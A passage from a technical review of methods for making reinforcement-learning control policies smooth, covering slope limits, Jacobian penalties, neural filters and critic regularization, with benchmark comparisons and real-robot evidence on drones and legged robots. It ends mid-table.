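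The normalization also has to run on the robot, because the controller needs J_f for every action it sends. Standard automatic differentiation takes one backward pass through the network per action component, which means 3 passes for Hopper and 17 for the standard simulated humanoid. Kwak and Hwang criticize both LipsNet and spectral normalization for requiring extra computation and for performance that varies strongly between environments. An engineer can avoid spectral normalization's extra computation on the robot by storing the normalized matrices once training ends. LipsNet's computation may also be manageable, since *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* applies the same normalization, with a second network that sets K, to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1.

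LipsNet works well when observations are noisy. *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested it on a simulated car making a double lane change, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 in the observations. Compared with an ordinary network, LipsNet cut the average change between consecutive actions from 0.964 to 0.221 and improved the return from −3.087 to −1.112.

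### Penalizing the derivative during training

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, replace the division with a penalty on the policy's Jacobian. The actor's loss becomes, in outline,

L + λ E‖J(o)‖

averaged over the observations in the batch. The trained controller then needs no Jacobian. Training becomes slower, because adjusting the weights to reduce a derivative means differentiating that derivative again. LipsNet's hard limit within each region also disappears, and the policy may be steep wherever the data never went.

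A penalty on the Jacobian is close to the spatial term in CAPS with a very small σ. It covers every direction, which a single random neighbour does not, but it measures the slope only at the visited state. In the tracking problem, for example, a policy that switches at zero incurs no Jacobian penalty at a gap of 0.5, where CAPS with σ = 0.5 still penalizes the switch. Training can therefore lower a Jacobian penalty by confining the policy's steep changes to narrow regions that contain few recorded states.

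Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, use a different derivative. They start from a limit on how fast the log-probability of an action may change with the observation, and relax it to a penalty that PPO can handle:

maximize J(π) − λ E‖∇_o log π(a|o)‖²

where J(π) is the expected return. If the actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and a fixed standard deviation σ in every component, then

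∇_o log π(a|o) = Jᵀ(a − μ)/σ²

where J is the Jacobian of the mean action. Averaging the squared length over the random action gives

(sum of the squared entries of J) / σ²

The penalty thus indirectly penalizes the Jacobian, and it takes little compute. Because log π is a single number, one backward pass gives its gradient no matter how many joints the robot has.

Dividing by σ² makes the penalty grow as the policy becomes less random. For the policy with J = (0.1, 5), the penalty is 25 when σ = 1 and 625 when σ = 0.2. PPO policies usually become less random as they improve, so a fixed λ smooths more strongly late in training, much as an increasing λ would. Training can also reduce the penalty by keeping the policy random, which is the wrong incentive for a controller that will run on its mean action.

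The action-Jacobian penalty of Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) avoids this dependence by penalizing the derivatives of the action itself. Computing all of them takes one backward pass per action component. Estimating the penalty takes less computation. The estimate uses a random vector v, whose components are independent with mean zero and variance 1, to compute ‖Jᵀv‖², whose average equals the sum of the squared entries of J. In the humanoid method, (a − μ)/σ already serves as v. The two penalties therefore encourage the same property and differ mainly in how they weight it during training.

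Like other spatial penalties, slope limits can suppress reactions that the task needs. This may be why LipsNet++ lost more return than the temporal penalty at equal smoothness in Ahn and colleagues' comparison.

### Filtering inside the network

Limiting the policy's slope weakens its response to both noise and real motion. A filter can treat the two differently if they occupy different frequencies, and two of the new network designs include a filter.

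LipsNet++ filters observations before they reach the controller. It converts a short history of observations to frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies each component by a trainable coefficient and converts the result back. Song and colleagues intend the trained coefficients to keep the frequencies that carry information about the task and suppress those that are mostly noise. The filter and the controller are trained together, so the controller can adapt to the delay that filtering causes, which it could not do if the filter were added after training. The history is part of the network's input, so the policy has no hidden memory.

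The length of the history limits how finely the filter can separate frequencies. With N readings at a sampling frequency f_s, the components lie f_s/N apart. Ten readings at 50 Hz give a spacing of 5 Hz, so a slow sway of 1 Hz has no component of its own and spreads over several. A longer history improves the resolution but enlarges the input and can lengthen the delay.

The smooth ODE network (SmODE), by Wang, Wang and colleagues, builds the filter into individual neurons. A neuron's internal state x follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

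dx/dt = f · (g − x)

Here g is a target and f a positive rate, and the network computes both from its current inputs. This is the equation of a first-order low-pass filter with time constant 1/f. If f and g stay constant for a time T, the state covers a fraction 1 − e^(−fT) of the distance to its target, which is about 10% when fT = 0.1 and 95% when fT = 3. A neuron with a low rate therefore barely responds to a brief disturbance, but the network can still react quickly when needed because f varies with the inputs.

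The actor's loss includes two penalties that encourage smooth behaviour. Penalizing the sum of the rates f makes the neurons filter more strongly, and penalizing the sum of h² keeps their targets, g = tanh(h), close to zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that |dx/dt| ≤ M·C, where M is the largest size of the target and C is a constant. This limits how fast the state changes with time, so it is closer to a rate limit on the command than to a limit on the policy's slope, although they present it as control over the Lipschitz constant. The bound is also weak before the penalties take effect. With the permitted parameter values, a single connection gives a rate of up to 2.5, so the bound on the speed is 5 per unit of time for a state that can only lie between −1 and 1. SmODE therefore encourages smoothness but does not guarantee much of it.

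Another weakness of the training procedure is that it starts every sampled observation with all neurons at zero when it updates the weights, whereas in the running controller each neuron carries its state from one control step to the next. The gradient therefore does not account for how a neuron's memory affects later actions, and the critic, an ordinary network, does not receive that memory as input, so the penalties must largely determine the amount of filtering.

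Even so, on the car's double lane change with noise of 0.2, SmODE reduced the average action change to 0.176, 82% below the ordinary network's, with a return of −0.926. LipsNet had already achieved a 77% reduction without any filter, so limiting the slope accounts for most of the achievable reduction on this task. The liquid time-constant network, an earlier network of ODE neurons, lowered the average action change only to 0.778, which suggests that memory in the neurons is not enough by itself.

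Wang and colleagues also trained policies on simulated robots with a variant of SAC, using five random seeds. The table gives results at the higher of two noise levels. Each cell shows the return, then the average change between consecutive actions.

| Task | Ordinary network | LipsNet | SmODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,108; 1.30 | 1,787; 1.21 | 2,532; 1.01 |
| Walker | 1,597; 1.80 | 4,981; 1.45 | 5,037; 1.30 |
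| Ant | 197; 2.30 | 1,532; 2.10 | 1,677; 1.93 |
| Humanoid | 10,567; 0.69 | 10,715; 0.62 | 10,746; 0.50 |

SmODE gave the smoothest actions on all four tasks, reducing action fluctuation by 16% to 28% compared with the ordinary network. LipsNet reduced it by 7% to 19%. These reductions are far smaller than those on the car. LipsNet accounted for nearly all of the improvement in return on Walker and Ant, and the filter clearly increased the return only on Hopper.

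The Walker figures are uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the same returns for SmODE but action changes of 1.03 instead of 1.30. A separate test on a simple linear system compared the same kind of network with and without the two penalties. At the highest noise level, the penalties reduced action changes by 12% and greatly reduced the loss of return. SmODE takes two to three times as long to train as an ordinary network because each decision requires six steps of an equation solver.

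### Smoothing the critic

In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, the actor follows the critic's gradient ∇_a Q. If that gradient points in different directions in two neighbouring states, training pushes the two actions apart, even if the best controller is smooth. A smoothness term in the actor's loss then has to counteract this effect at every update, whereas smoothing the critic removes the difference between the gradients that causes it.

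The obvious approach is to limit the critic's slope, by spectral normalization or a penalty on its derivatives. Gogianu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that normalizing one layer of the value network greatly improved an agent that plays Atari games. They recovered most of the improvement just by changing the size of the weight updates, so a smoother value function was probably not the main cause. Their agent also chose among discrete actions and had no actor to follow ∇_a Q. In continuous control, L2C2's value term had little effect on action smoothness.

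Limiting the slope of Q is also the wrong constraint for smooth actions. The actor follows a first derivative of Q, so the movement of its target depends on second derivatives. Adding a ripple of 0.001 sin(50s + 50a) to Q changes its slope by at most 0.05, which a slope limit would barely restrict. But the ripple changes the second derivatives by up to 2.5, enough to create several peaks in a critic whose curvature is otherwise 1.

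Flattening the critic can even make the policy rougher. Take again the critic Q(s, a) = −c(a − ks)², whose best action is ks, and suppose that estimation error adds a small tilt, e·a. The best action according to the critic is then

ks + e/(2c)

If the error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from state to state, the action swings by 0.02 when c = 5 and by 0.2 when c = 0.5. A penalty that flattens Q by lowering c from 5 to 0.5 therefore increases the jitter tenfold unless it also reduces the error tenfold.

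Lee, Kwak and colleagues derive PAVE from their analysis of the critic, in which the limit on the movement of the best action is M/μ. PAVE therefore regularizes the critic to keep its action gradient consistent between nearby states (a small M) while preserving its curvature in the action (μ). Without the curvature term, lowering c would satisfy the penalty on M but leave the policy's slope at k, which is also the flaw in SR²L's critic penalty.

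PAVE leaves the actor's network and loss unchanged, so it adds no computation when the controller runs. It gives no guarantee about the trained policy, because the M/μ bound applies to the critic's best action, which the actor may not have reached. PPO gains little from this approach because its actor does not follow ∇_a Q.

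## Comparisons in simulation with clean and noisy observations

Each method so far made actions smoother in the experiments published with it, usually with a slightly lower return. To rank the methods, researchers have to train several of them under the same conditions.

### The 2020 results for CAPS

Mysore and colleagues compared CAPS only with the unregularized base algorithms. They trained 11 agents for each combination of four tasks and four algorithms, and chose the penalty weights for each combination by ablation study. Each cell gives the mean reward without and with CAPS, then the smoothness score (multiplied by 1,000; lower is smoother) without and with CAPS.

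| Algorithm | Pendulum | LunarLander | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −145.6 → −188.2; 47.6 → 7.09 | 217.0 → 182.0; 34.9 → 16.7 | −4.26 → −5.03; 4.56 → 3.69 | 225 → 253; 2.73 → 1.31 |
| SAC | −139.9 → −165.8; 9.32 → 4.93 | 277.6 → 281.9; 8.14 → 7.62 | −5.96 → −6.25; 5.99 → 5.00 | 3366 → 4209; 6.53 → 6.11 |
| TD3 | −152.7 → −172.8; 43.9 → 5.92 | 271.1 → 270.3; 37.9 → 16.7 | −6.52 → −6.34; 5.70 → 4.63 | 3088 → 3872; 9.09 → 7.89 |
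| PPO | −668.6 → −590.4; 9.29 → 8.09 | 169.1 → 140.7; 11.4 → 10.0 | −4.37 → −4.69; 4.49 → 3.38 | 3735 → 4257; 6.09 → 1.60 |

CAPS lowered the smoothness score in all 16 cases, but the reward fell in nine of them. With TD3 on Pendulum, for example, the score fell from 43.9 to 5.92 and the reward from −152.7 to −172.8. Mysore and colleagues explain that the smoother agents took longer to reach the goal. On Ant, the reward rose with all four algorithms, but the gains are uncertain because the reward varied so much between agents (a standard deviation of 1,522 for plain SAC).

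Scores fell by between 6% and 87%. Mysore and colleagues attribute the modest reductions on Reacher and Ant to the dynamics of those tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO's score on Ant fell by 74%.

### Combining penalties with network designs

In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods using PPO on eight tasks, with nine random seeds per task. Four of the tasks came from the CAPS experiments. In another, a robot hand turned a cube (ShadowHand). In the remaining three, a four-legged robot imitated a recorded gait, followed velocity commands or stood on its hind legs.

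The methods included CAPS, L2C2, LipsNet, spectral normalization of the output layer only, and Liu-Lipschitz, a network that learns a slope limit for each layer. Christmann and colleagues also proposed two hybrids, which train LipsNet with either the CAPS or the L2C2 penalty. The table gives the mean return followed by the smoothness score for four of the tasks.

| Method | Ant | LunarLander | ShadowHand | Velocity |
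|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 833; 1.94 | 170; 0.624 | 5025; 1.82 | 5.98; 0.40 |
| CAPS | 1027; 1.11 | −117; 0.220 | 4421; 1.63 | 5.99; 0.40 |
| L2C2 | 791; 1.49 | 192; 0.543 | 5190; 1.64 | 5.86; 0.52 |
| Spectral normalization | 1108; 0.70 | −126; 0.390 | 166; 0.09 | 5.71; 0.35 |
| Liu-Lipschitz | 137; 1.07 | 92; 0.623 | 1213; 1.28 | 5.34; 0.24 |
| LipsNet | 959; 1.38 | 114; 0.550 | 4784; 1.77 | 5.86; 0.30 |
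| LipsNet + CAPS | 1683; 0.75 | −304; 0.059 | 3923; 1.58 | 5.91; 0.28 |
| LipsNet + L2C2 | 1684; 0.87 | −281; 0.095 | 4913; 1.57 | 5.83; 0.26 |

On nearly every task, each hybrid was smoother than either of the methods it combines. Christmann and colleagues rate LipsNet + L2C2 the best method in simulation, with an average smoothness improvement of 26.8% and a worst-case performance loss of 2.8%. Both figures exclude Ant and LunarLander, because results on those tasks varied widely between methods. The hybrid doubled the return on Ant, so excluding that task works against it. But on LunarLander its return fell from 170 to −281, a complete failure that the 2.8% figure doesn't include.

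Christmann and colleagues suspect that the LunarLander policies got stuck optimizing smoothness before they had learned the task. Short training may have made this worse, since policies were trained for only 150,000 steps on Pendulum and 400,000 on the other three standard tasks. Plain PPO reached −944 on Pendulum, but −218 in a later comparison with tuned settings. This half of the benchmark therefore compares policies that were still learning, which disadvantages any method that slows learning.

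On the robot tasks, the CAPS weights were a tenth of their values on the standard tasks, and on the three walking tasks its smoothness scores were within 0.02 of plain PPO's. These results give little evidence of what CAPS could do with larger weights. L2C2 has the same score, 0.52 ± 0.15, on the velocity and imitation tasks, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Kwak and Hwang found a similar benefit from hybrids trained with SAC. On Hopper, adding CAPS to LipsNet lowered its score from 0.838 to 0.650, and adding ASAP instead lowered it to 0.381. ASAP alone scored 0.498 but had a higher return than its hybrid with LipsNet, 3,448 against 3,105.

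### Six methods on clean observations

The broadest comparison under noise comes from Ahn and colleagues, who tested CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, LipsNet++ and their own method, CATS. They used PPO and SAC on five tasks, with ten training runs per case, and evaluated each policy on ten new seeds. The base algorithms used tuned settings from a public collection, so the baselines were reasonably strong.

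The first table shows the results for PPO without noise, as mean return and then smoothness score.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | LunarLander | Pendulum | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1411; 1.464 | 2658; 1.162 | 221; 0.209 | −218; 0.469 | 3510; 1.682 |
| CAPS | 1873; 1.222 | 2440; 0.471 | 206; 0.214 | −175; 0.421 | 3626; 0.505 |
| L2C2 | 1262; 1.515 | 2704; 1.502 | 208; 0.211 | −185; 0.452 | 3342; 1.744 |
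| Grad-CAPS | 2354; 1.180 | 3309; 0.578 | 218; 0.215 | −191; 0.451 | 3384; 0.626 |
| ASAP | 2807; 1.111 | 2780; 0.441 | 191; 0.213 | −223; 0.449 | 3754; 0.490 |
| LipsNet++ | 2297; 0.266 | 1878; 0.543 | 135; 0.144 | −671; 0.553 | 2344; 0.993 |
| CATS | 2973; 0.127 | 3002; 0.222 | 227; 0.194 | −184; 0.343 | 4071; 0.407 |

The second shows the same for SAC.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | LunarLander | Pendulum | Walker |
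|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3656; 2.286 | 2656; 1.507 | 276; 0.424 | −149; 0.984 | 4189; 1.268 |
| CAPS | 3482; 2.264 | 2856; 1.235 | 269; 0.355 | −177; 0.376 | 4651; 1.178 |
| L2C2 | 2927; 2.276 | 2965; 1.249 | 273; 0.441 | −150; 1.189 | 4413; 1.081 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3609; 1.940 | 2978; 0.898 | 250; 0.371 | −149; 0.504 | 4381; 0.905 |
| ASAP | 3588; 1.383 | 3014; 0.655 | 276; 0.248 | −148; 0.485 | 4466; 0.795 |
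| LipsNet++ | 4283; 2.264 | 2570; 0.886 | 260; 0.358 | −148; 0.694 | 4419; 1.093 |
| CATS | 4251; 0.557 | 3046; 0.259 | 278; 0.196 | −149; 0.291 | 4714; 0.419 |

CATS was the smoothest method in nine of the ten cases and reduced the score by 63% on average. The exception was PPO on LunarLander, where LipsNet++ was smoother but lost 39% of the return. ASAP had the next largest average reduction, at 38%, and L2C2 made actions slightly rougher on average.

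The evidence on return is weaker. CATS had a higher mean return than the base algorithm in all ten cases, but on Ant, Hopper and Walker the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every case except PPO on Ant. Ahn and colleagues note that CATS was the only method that never reduced the mean return on those three tasks. ASAP failed to match this only because its mean return on SAC Ant was 68 points below the base algorithm's, with an interval of ±790. The results support the claim that CATS smooths strongly without an evident loss of return, but they don't show that it generally raises the return.

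Ahn and colleagues did not tune all the methods equally. They tried all eight combinations of LipsNet++'s published settings on a set of benchmark tasks, and the same number of settings for CATS. For both methods, they chose the smoothest setting whose mean return stayed above the lower confidence limit of the base algorithm. For CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP, they used the settings that Kwak and Hwang had collected for their own experiments with different base settings.

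Some of those settings look too weak. CAPS changed SAC's score on Ant by only 1%. On Hopper, SAC with CAPS scored 1.235, while a plain temporal penalty with a constant weight reached 0.314 in the same researchers' ramp experiment. CAPS also includes a temporal penalty, so much of the gap between CAPS and CATS probably comes from the choice of weight.

Giving each method eight tuning trials also covers far more of the possibilities for CATS, which has one setting to choose, than for the other methods, which have up to four. Having fewer settings is still a practical advantage, as is the short training time of CATS.

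### Adding noise to the observations

Ahn and colleagues then tested the Hopper and Walker policies, which had trained without noise, with random errors added to their observations. For each observed quantity, they drew an independent error uniformly between −σ and +σ times that quantity's standard deviation under the base algorithm. At the highest noise level, σ = 0.5, the largest possible error is half a standard deviation and the root-mean-square error is 0.29 standard deviations. Ahn and colleagues did not include Grad-CAPS in this test, although it had the highest return for PPO on Hopper without noise.

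On Hopper, the results at two of the noise levels were as follows, again as return and then smoothness score.

| Method | PPO, σ = 0.2 | PPO, σ = 0.5 | SAC, σ = 0.2 | SAC, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2299; 1.730 | 1343; 1.936 | 2176; 2.479 | 1114; 2.501 |
| CAPS | 2205; 0.693 | 1500; 1.005 | 2063; 1.838 | 1063; 1.882 |
| L2C2 | 2236; 1.808 | 1404; 1.981 | 2083; 1.988 | 1233; 2.239 |
| ASAP | 2172; 0.675 | 1343; 0.929 | 2427; 1.401 | 1427; 1.843 |
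| LipsNet++ | 1670; 0.708 | 1228; 0.999 | 2161; 1.177 | 1384; 1.457 |
| CATS | 2428; 0.393 | 1743; 0.627 | 2811; 0.934 | 1846; 1.429 |

On Walker, they were:

| Method | PPO, σ = 0.2 | PPO, σ = 0.5 | SAC, σ = 0.2 | SAC, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3301; 2.227 | 1652; 2.307 | 4032; 1.982 | 2902; 2.591 |
| CAPS | 3831; 0.706 | 2398; 0.961 | 4468; 1.789 | 3082; 2.258 |
| L2C2 | 2841; 2.095 | 1554; 2.244 | 4393; 1.772 | 3492; 2.511 |
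| ASAP | 3418; 0.812 | 2079; 1.203 | 4398; 1.481 | 2987; 2.091 |
| LipsNet++ | 2521; 1.183 | 2109; 1.455 | 4430; 1.581 | 3692; 2.328 |
| CATS | 3588; 0.690 | 2427; 1.116 | 4673; 1.078 | 3583; 1.710 |

CATS was smoother than the base algorithm and had a higher mean return at every noise level, for both tasks and both algorithms. The 95% confidence intervals for return do not overlap for SAC on Hopper at σ = 0.3 and above, but they overlap in all other cases. Checking for overlap is a cautious test, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real. However, the results at different noise levels come from the same ten policies, so they are not independent evidence.

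A smoother policy did not always get a higher return under noise. With SAC on Hopper, CAPS was smoother than plain SAC at every noise level, and the smoothness intervals do not overlap from σ = 0.1 upwards. But its mean return was lower from σ = 0.2 upwards, with 2,063 ± 486 against 2,176 ± 548 at σ = 0.2 and 1,063 ± 270 against 1,114 ± 161 at σ = 0.5. These return intervals overlap heavily, so CAPS may not have reduced the return, but the extra smoothness gave no visible protection against noise.

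Policies that differ in smoothness can also earn similar returns under noise. With SAC on Walker at σ = 0.4, L2C2 and CATS had almost the same return (4,187 and 4,184), although the L2C2 policy was much rougher, with a smoothness score of 2.434 against 1.630. Plain SAC was about as rough as L2C2 but returned only 3,427. The smoothness score therefore does not reliably predict how much return a policy will keep under noise.

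The ranking changes again when methods are compared by the share of return they lose to noise instead of by final return. LipsNet++ kept the largest share of its noise-free return at σ = 0.5 in three of the four cases. With PPO on Walker, it lost only 10%, against 40% for CATS and 53% for plain PPO. But its noise-free return was so low that CATS still had the higher return under noise. Final return is the better measure for choosing a controller at a known noise level, while relative loss better shows how noise affects a given policy.

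The smoothness advantage of CATS also shrinks as noise grows. With SAC on Hopper, its score rises from 0.259 without noise to 1.429 at σ = 0.5, close to the 1.457 of LipsNet++. With PPO on Walker, CAPS is smoother than CATS from σ = 0.3 upwards. One would expect this from a method without a spatial penalty.

*POISE* contains a second noise test on Hopper and Walker, using TD3. Its method, also called POISE, regularizes the critic so that the critic's best action changes less between states. POISE had a lower smoothness score than CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP and PAVE at every noise level, though this result concerns only smoothness.

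### What random noise tests

Random noise tests how a policy copes with errors unrelated to its weaknesses. Errors in different observed quantities partly cancel, as do errors at successive steps, especially when the machine's inertia averages them out.

As a simple case, suppose that an action has the same slope k with respect to each of n observed quantities, and that each observation error lies between −ε and ε. Independent uniform errors change the action by a root-mean-square amount of kε√(n/3). If every error has magnitude ε and pushes the action in the same direction, the change is kεn. Hopper has 11 observed quantities, so the two changes are 1.9kε and 11kε, and the second is nearly six times as large. Random errors almost never produce the larger change, but an adversary could choose errors that do.

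Tests with independent noise also reveal little about how a policy handles a sensor that always reads high or observations that arrive late. *POISE* includes a test with observations delayed by one step. On Hopper, the return of its own method rose by 2%, while the other methods lost 31% to 57%. On Walker, its own method lost 24% and the others lost 11% to 43%, so at least one rougher policy coped better with the delay.

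### Rankings that change between papers

In every comparison here, the researchers' own method or hybrid ranks first, at least on smoothness. *ZAPS-DA* (2026), which trains a second actor to imitate a smoothed version of the main policy's actions, reports about 4.6 times the jitter reduction of CAPS at its best setting. This is partly to be expected, since researchers seldom publish a method that does worse than its predecessors, but it means that the results for methods they did not invent are often more informative.

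Four papers tested overlapping sets of methods with SAC on Walker. Raw scores depend on the base settings, so the table gives the change in each score relative to plain SAC in the same paper. Negative numbers mean smoother actions, and a dash means the paper did not test the method.

| Method | Kwak and Hwang | Ko and colleagues | Ahn and colleagues | *POISE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | −1% | 0% | −7% | −6% |
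| L2C2 | +4% | +21% | −15% | – |
| Grad-CAPS | −26% | −22% | −29% | −22% |
| ASAP | −30% | +2% | −37% | −26% |
| PAVE | – | −5% | – | −20% |

The results for CAPS and Grad-CAPS are consistent. ASAP produced the smoothest actions of the listed methods in three papers, but had no effect in the experiments by Ko and colleagues. The results for L2C2 differ even in sign.

Different settings cannot easily explain all of this, because Ko and colleagues and *POISE* both followed the experimental protocol of PAVE, with five seeds each. Their results still differ. With TD3 on Walker, PAVE was 18% smoother than plain TD3 in *POISE* but 3% rougher in Ko and colleagues' paper. With TD3 on Ant, Grad-CAPS raised the mean return by 13% in *POISE* but lowered it by 12% in Ko and colleagues' paper. With five training runs per case, differences of this size are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

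The reported reductions are much larger for the newest methods. POISE lowered the TD3 score by an average factor of 5.9 over six tasks, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. However, the POISE weight for each task was chosen on the same runs that were reported. With a single weight fixed using separate seeds, the smoothing was as strong (a factor of 6.2), but the loss of return on Hopper grew from 11% to 26%.

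POISE and DAMPER, the method of Ko and colleagues, were not tested against each other, but their results can be roughly compared because they share a protocol. With TD3 on Walker, DAMPER scored 0.346 with a return of 4,275, and POISE scored 0.358 with a return of 4,503. DAMPER was smoother on Hopper (0.240 against 0.561) and POISE was smoother on LunarLander (0.110 against 0.313). Both times, the smoother method had the lower return.

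## Energy use, wear and transfer to real robots

A lower smoothness score in a simulator means the commands changed less, but simulated motors usually don't overheat, wear out or respond late. In tests of smoother policies on a drone, walking robots, a robot arm and model cars, researchers measured lower current, less mechanical work and, in some cases, more completed tasks. Longer service life is mostly inferred from those measurements.

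### What rapid commands do to a machine

In a standard electric motor, torque is proportional to current, while the heat in the windings is proportional to the square of the current. Suppose a joint needs the torque that 5 A provides. A current that alternates between 15 A and −5 A provides the same average torque as a steady 5 A, but its mean square is 125 A² rather than 25 A², so it produces five times the heat.

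Torque reversals also wear gears, because the teeth have a small gap between them and strike the other side each time they cross it. Quadrotors usually drive their propellers directly, so heat and battery drain matter more for them. Speeding up a propeller takes a burst of current, and the motor recovers little of that energy when the propeller slows down.

Real actuators also cannot follow very rapid commands. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that simulators often assume unlimited actuator bandwidth and no torque limits, so policies learn to rely on abrupt torque changes that a real motor can't produce. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for jitter in humanoid robot policies trained with idealized motors.

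For example, if a policy makes 50 decisions a second, the fastest oscillation it can command is 25 Hz. A motor that responds like a first-order filter with a time constant of 20 milliseconds reproduces that oscillation at 30% of its intended size, with a phase lag of 72 degrees. The same motor reproduces a 1 Hz movement at 99% of its size, with a lag of only 7 degrees. A simulator with ideal motors would reproduce both perfectly, so its predictions are nearly right for a smooth policy but badly wrong for one that jitters.

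This is the main reason to expect smoothness to help with sim-to-real transfer. An engineer could instead add the delay to the simulator, so that jitter would stop working during training.

### Current draw on a quadrotor

The most direct electrical evidence comes from the drone in the CAPS paper. Its controller received the pilot's desired rotation rates about three axes and set the motors to match them. Mysore and colleagues compared their policies with Neuroflight, an earlier flight-control system that replaces the hand-tuned controller with a neural network trained in a simulator. Neuroflight tracked commands well, but its motor signals oscillated so much that the motors could overheat, and only a handful of its trained agents were fit to fly.

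Mysore and colleagues obtained the best Neuroflight agent from its developers and trained their own agents with the same algorithm (PPO) and network architecture. They also flew a tuned PID controller. The table gives tracking error in degrees per second and the smoothness score multiplied by 1,000, and ± shows the variation over ten trained agents.

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Current in flight (A) | Smoothness score in flight |
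|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 11.36 ± 2.19 | 7.82 ± 2.42 | 7.59 ± 2.24 | 1.10 ± 0.32 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 16.66 ± 4.57 | 14.85 ± 6.85 | 4.59 ± 2.70 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| PPO, both terms (CAPS) | 9.26 ± 1.03 | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight. Mysore and colleagues call this a reduction of almost 80% in power consumption, although their table gives current, and power also depends on voltage. Battery voltage sags under heavy load, so the true power saving was probably slightly smaller. With the same battery capacity, the drone could fly four to five times as long.

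The saving came with a tracking error 79% higher than Neuroflight's. The researchers considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. CAPS drew 40% less current than the PID controller on average, but its error was 85% higher, and the CAPS agents varied enough that some probably drew about as much current as PID.

Less jitter explains only part of the lower current. The agents with only the temporal term had a rougher signal than PID but drew slightly less current. The agents with only the spatial term had a rougher signal than the CAPS agents but also drew slightly less current, and their tracking was by far the worst. A drone that responds weakly to the pilot needs less current whether or not its commands are smooth. In simulation, CAPS reduced both the amplitude and the oscillation of the motor signal, so some of the saving may come from gentler flying.

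A difference in reward also confounds the comparison with Neuroflight. Neuroflight trained on a heavily engineered reward, while the CAPS agents trained on the tracking error plus a term that maintained a minimum thrust of about 30%. Mysore and colleagues suspect that Neuroflight overfitted to its complicated reward in the simulated dynamics, so the simpler reward could account for some of the improvement.

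In simulation, they separated the two explanations by training PPO on the tracking error alone, with and without CAPS. Tracking was similar, but the motor signal was far smoother with CAPS, so the simpler reward did not produce the smoothness by itself. They did not add CAPS to Neuroflight's reward, and they did not report a flight with an unsmoothed agent trained on the simpler reward, which they considered unlikely to be safe. How much each change contributed in flight is therefore unknown.

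The other confound is that Neuroflight's row describes one selected agent, while the CAPS row averages ten. This probably works against CAPS, since its average is compared with Neuroflight's best agent. The table also gives no estimate of how much Neuroflight agents vary. All ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, a practical advantage that the averages don't show.

Mysore and colleagues also present CAPS's nearly identical errors in simulation and flight as a sign of good transfer, which they credit partly to the simpler reward. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every other controller had a lower error in flight than in simulation. Even the error of the PID controller, which involves no learning, fell by more than half. The flight test may have been easier, in which case CAPS was the only method that did not benefit.

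### Work and stability in walking robots

Kobayashi and Yamanaka's *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* tested L2C2-v2 on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It compared policies trained with no added regularization, with the simplified L2C2 and with L2C2-v2. All three were trained in simulation for 20,000 iterations with Unitree's default settings, including the reward terms for smooth motion. Because the rewards were the same, the experiment measured the effect of adding the new penalty to those terms.

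The robot then followed a fixed sequence of six velocity commands: forward, back, left, right, and a turn in each direction. Each command lasted 1.5 seconds, with a half-second pause after it. The researchers ran the sequence ten times with each policy.

L2C2-v2 tracked the commands about as accurately as the policy without added regularization, and it significantly reduced joint velocities, joint torques and the estimated work. It also reduced the vertical acceleration of the robot's body, which the researchers interpret as a softer impact when the feet land. Earlier, at 8,000 iterations, L2C2-v2 tracked worse than the other methods, so the added smoothness seems to have slowed learning. The simplified L2C2 smoothed the policy slightly at 8,000 iterations without losing accuracy, but by the end of training its scores had deteriorated on nearly every measure.

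Kobayashi and Yamanaka estimated the work figure from the product of joint torque and joint velocity, which is mechanical power, and did not measure battery use. A motor that holds a leg still under load does no mechanical work but still draws current and heats up. Lower torque should reduce that loss too, so the electrical saving could be larger or smaller than the estimate. They also scaled each measure by its largest value over all trials, so the results show which policy did better but not how many joules it saved.

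Ten runs of the same trained policy measure how much the robot's behaviour varies, but not how much the policy would change if it were trained again. This matters most for the simplified L2C2, whose decline could be due to one unlucky training run. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest instead that its weak regularization destabilized training.

A harder test removed the pauses and doubled the sideways velocity. The policy without added regularization lost its balance and fell, while the L2C2-v2 policy followed the commands. The evidence is a video with no count of falls, so it shows a difference in one case but not how often it would occur. It counts against the worry that a smooth controller must be too slow for sudden changes. However, the test changed the robot's velocity commands and did not disturb its sensors.

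Chen and colleagues measured energy use in simulated humanoid robots, comparing their Lipschitz-constrained policy (LCP), which penalizes the gradient of the log-probability, with smoothness rewards, a low-pass filter and no smoothing. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it in 1,000 simulated environments for ten seconds. Jitter here means the third derivative over time.

| Method | Action jitter | Joint position jitter | Energy measure | Task return |
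|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 ± 4.72 | 0.41 ± 0.08 | 42.68 ± 10.27 | 28.87 ± 0.85 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 ± 3.00 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 32.83 ± 5.50 | 24.98 ± 1.29 |
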